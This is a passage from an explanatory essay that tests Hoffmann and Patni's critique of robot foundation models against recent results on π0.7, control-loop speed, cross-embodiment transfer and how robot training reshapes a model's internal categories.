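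Robots now learn from their own mistakes to some extent. π0.7's training data include trials that earlier models ran without an operator, including failures. Labels for speed, quality and mistakes let the network learn from a bad attempt without imitating it. A version trained without these trials did worse on every task the researchers compared. Such trials can supply the kind of example missing from the imaginary kitchen robot's record, in which nobody had ever squeezed a paper cup too hard. π0.7 still learned from a record of earlier models' attempts, but in March 2026 Physical Intelligence announced a method that lets a robot improve at precise tasks through a few hours of trial and error. Hoffmann and Patni's objection therefore now applies only to robots trained solely on demonstrations. They had recommended learning by trial and error in a single body.

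An animal has many loops running at once, some much faster than others. Hoffmann and Patni found one loop, running three to ten times a second, which they considered too slow for real tasks. At that rate, a gripper moving at 20 centimeters a second travels 2 to 7 centimeters between commands. π0.7 sends most of its robots 50 commands a second, which cuts the distance to 4 millimeters.

However, the robot carries out 15 or 25 commands from each batch, so new images change the plan only every 0.3 or 0.5 seconds. By that measure, π0.7's main loop is no faster than the ones Hoffmann and Patni criticized. A simple program now also keeps each joint on its planned course, and a separate model can draw a picture of the next goal at least every four seconds. These extra loops answer the complaint about a single time scale, but the fastest one corrects only the joints and cannot detect that a paper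 cup is starting to buckle.

Finally, Hoffmann and Patni say that a body and its controller should be matched in complexity, and that these robots have "a gigantic brain" with few possible actions. The mismatch persists in π0.7, which has about 5 billion parameters and typically controls two six-joint arms, each with a gripper. But it is weak evidence by itself, because the network also has to understand instructions and recognize thousands of kinds of objects.

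Hoffmann and Patni conclude that this approach is a modern version of Shakey's design, in which a robot senses, thinks and then acts. The two are somewhat similar, since the model in *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) can write a note such as "move the gripper to the left" before it moves, which improves its results on long tasks. But unlike Shakey, these models learn their internal states from data and can look again within a second. Hoffmann repeated the main criticism in late 2025, calling the treatment of the body in these models "very shallow".

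### One controller, many bodies

Robot developers now rely on cross-embodiment training, in which one controller learns from the data of robots with different bodies. This seems to conflict with the idea that the body shapes thought, since different bodies should then need different controllers. The largest early project, Open X-Embodiment, combined sixty datasets from 21 institutions. According to *Weights or Skills* (2026), the datasets contained over a million recordings of 22 kinds of robot. In several cases, a controller trained on the mixture did better than controllers trained on one robot's data.

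Hoffmann and Patni explain this success by saying that the controller never dealt with different bodies. It issued seven numbers: three for the gripper's position, three for its orientation, and one for how far it was open. Each robot's own software then worked out how to move the joints. Take an arm whose upper and lower segments both have length L. To hold its gripper at a distance r from the shoulder, it must bend its elbow to the angle θ, where

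cos θ = 1 − r² / (2L²)

To hold its gripper 30 centimeters from its shoulder, a robot arm with two 30-centimeter segments needs an elbow angle of 60°, while one with two 50-centimeter segments needs about 35°. The controller sends both arms the same command and receives no information about the difference between their bodies.

π0.7 is a problem for this explanation, because in its tests on transfer between robots it commanded the joints directly. The researchers had collected shirt-folding data mostly on small, light two-armed robots. They then asked the model to fold shirts with a pair of UR5e arms, which are longer and much heavier, and for which they had no laundry data at all. It succeeded 80% of the time. Ten expert operators who had never folded a shirt with these arms succeeded 80.6% of the time.

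The model also changed its technique. Operators of the small robots usually tilted the gripper to press the cloth against the table, but on the UR5e the model gripped the cloth from directly above, which suits the larger arms better. It put a shirt into a bag with one tall arm, although the operators of the small robot had needed a second arm to hold the bag open. The shape of the body therefore affected behavior, which is part of what embodiment requires.

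This result has limits. The training data included other tasks on the UR5e, so the body wasn't new to the model, and all the robots had grippers with two parallel fingers. A model that drew pictures of the next goal also improved the folding. The researchers add that with such a large dataset, it is hard to be sure which tasks are new.

Transfer to a robot that is absent from the training data is harder, and some of the best methods work by hiding the body, as Hoffmann and Patni would expect. *Cloak* (Piseno, Tevet and Liu, 2026) covers up the gripper in images from the robot's wrist camera. A model trained this way with one gripper could use a different gripper, a different arm and even a five-fingered hand without further training. *LAP* (Zha, 2026) trains a model on movements written out in ordinary language. The model succeeded in over half of its attempts on unfamiliar robots, about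 twice the rate of the best earlier models. Google DeepMind's smaller model, which runs on the robot itself, does need some further training, but it adapts to a new two-armed robot after a few hours, usually with fewer than 200 examples.

The test is also less decisive than it looks, because one controller doesn't have to treat all bodies alike. π0.7 receives the joint positions as input, so the same network can compute one movement for a short arm and another for a long one. A shared controller's success shows that different bodies don't need separate networks, but it doesn't show whether the network categorizes things differently depending on the body it controls.

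### Does variety cost anything?

Hoffmann and Patni also predict that each robot will gain less from the others' data as the bodies become more varied and the shared model represents more of their differences. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) reports a result from Open X-Embodiment that fits this prediction. The shared model beat the original method in four of five settings with little data, but where data was plentiful it did no better than a model trained on one robot alone. *Cross-Embodiment Offline Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Robot Datasets* (2026) found that sharing data across robots could impair learning, most likely when the bodies varied a lot and most of the recordings showed poor performance. With expert recordings, the shared controller learned as well as separate ones.

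Walking robots provide evidence on the other side. *What Transfers in Robot Learning* (2026) describes controllers trained on about 1,000 simulated bodies. Controllers trained on more bodies coped better with new ones, including a physical four-legged robot and a humanoid. *Intelligence Across Embodiments* (2026) reports that, for walking, adding bodies helped more than adding data from the same bodies. *H-Zero* (2025) reports similar results among humanoids, though performance fell when the controller also had to move the waist and upper body. These results only partly contradict Hoffmann and Patni, who had allowed that sharing might work for movement.

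For handling objects, the benefit depends on the data. *Data Analogies Enable Efficient Cross-Embodiment Transfer* (2026) found that variety alone helped less than matched recordings, in which two robots do the same task and the researchers align the steps. In the Gemini Robotics 1.5 experiments, the humanoid was the least like the other robots and had the fewest recordings, yet it gained the most from their data. A training method for aligning the robots helped the humanoid less than it helped the others. The trade-off thus appears in some settings but not all. A robot with little data of its own can gain a lot from the data of very different robots, and the gain shrinks as its own data accumulate.

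### What robot training does to a model's categories

Learning to control a robot might change a model's categories or only teach it new movements. Milano and Nolfi's comparison can't show which happens, because it didn't follow one model as it learned to act.

Studies that follow one model as it learns to act mostly find that the training damages its existing abilities. Hancock, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Actions as Language*, report that it often weakens a model's reasoning and its understanding of images and text. *Bring Back Language to Actions* (2026) reports that models largely lose these abilities.

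In *Semantic Anchoring for Robotic Action Representations*, Xu, Shi and colleagues (2026) tracked this loss while π0 trained on simulated household tasks. At intervals, they tested how often a small program could match the network's internal state to the right instruction. The rate began at 62.74%, fell sharply, partly recovered and fell again. Meanwhile, the robot kept getting better at familiar tasks, but its success on altered versions followed the matching rate. Ranking the six checkpoints by each measure gave the same order except for one swap of neighbors, a rank correlation of 0.943.

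Six checkpoints from one model are limited evidence, but Xu and colleagues also tested an intervention. When they added a training goal that kept the internal states in line with the instructions, π0's average success on another set of simulated tasks rose from 36.1% to 43.8%, which suggests that the lost structure had been useful. Li and colleagues found a similar benefit in the codes that many models use for movements. Codes that preserved enough information to reconstruct the instruction led to 71.9% success in simulation, compared with 42.7% for codes designed only to reproduce the movement. Some of the new codes came to stand for particular verbs, such as "flip".

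Häon's finding that most word themes survive robot training can be consistent with this because the measurements differ. A network can keep a vector for "slow" and still begin to sort situations by superficial cues, such as the layout of a familiar table. In *VLA-Trace*, Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026) also found that robot training changes models in different ways, mainly reorganizing the text side of π0.5 and the image side of OpenVLA. Both models often ignored small changes to an instruction.

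These changes look like effects of narrow training data rather than a new set of categories suited to a gripper, so engineers try to prevent them. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* (2025), a review, describes a trend toward keeping the movement network's training from altering the language and image network, and π0.7 uses a version of this. Such shielding would make it hard for the body to shape the model's categories.

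Two experiments come closer to showing a body's signals reorganizing what a network has learned. *Contrastive Representation Regularization for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) used recordings of a robot opening microwave and cabinet doors in different kitchens. A model trained on images and text grouped the scenes by what the kitchens looked like. After the researchers trained its internal states to reflect the robot's posture, it grouped them by how far the robot had got with the door. The new grouping refers to a body, but the researchers built it into the training goal, so the experiment doesn't show that a robot would arrive at it by itself.

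*Minimal Embodiment Enables Efficient Learning of Number Concepts in Robot* (2026) reports that a network given both motor signals and images learned numbers better than one given images alone. With a tenth of the training data, the network given motor signals reached 96.8% accuracy, and it arranged the numbers in a line from small to large. As with the iCub's fingers, the motor signals may have helped only by supplying the order of the numbers.

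A controller that can run different bodies allows a more direct test. Gemini Robotics 2 can run both a five-fingered hand and a two-fingered gripper. Researchers could show it the same jars, flasks and plates while it controls each of them, and use representational similarity analysis to compare how it arranges the objects internally. Because the network and the objects would stay the same, a difference that appeared when the hand changed, but not when the test was repeated with the same hand, would come from the body.
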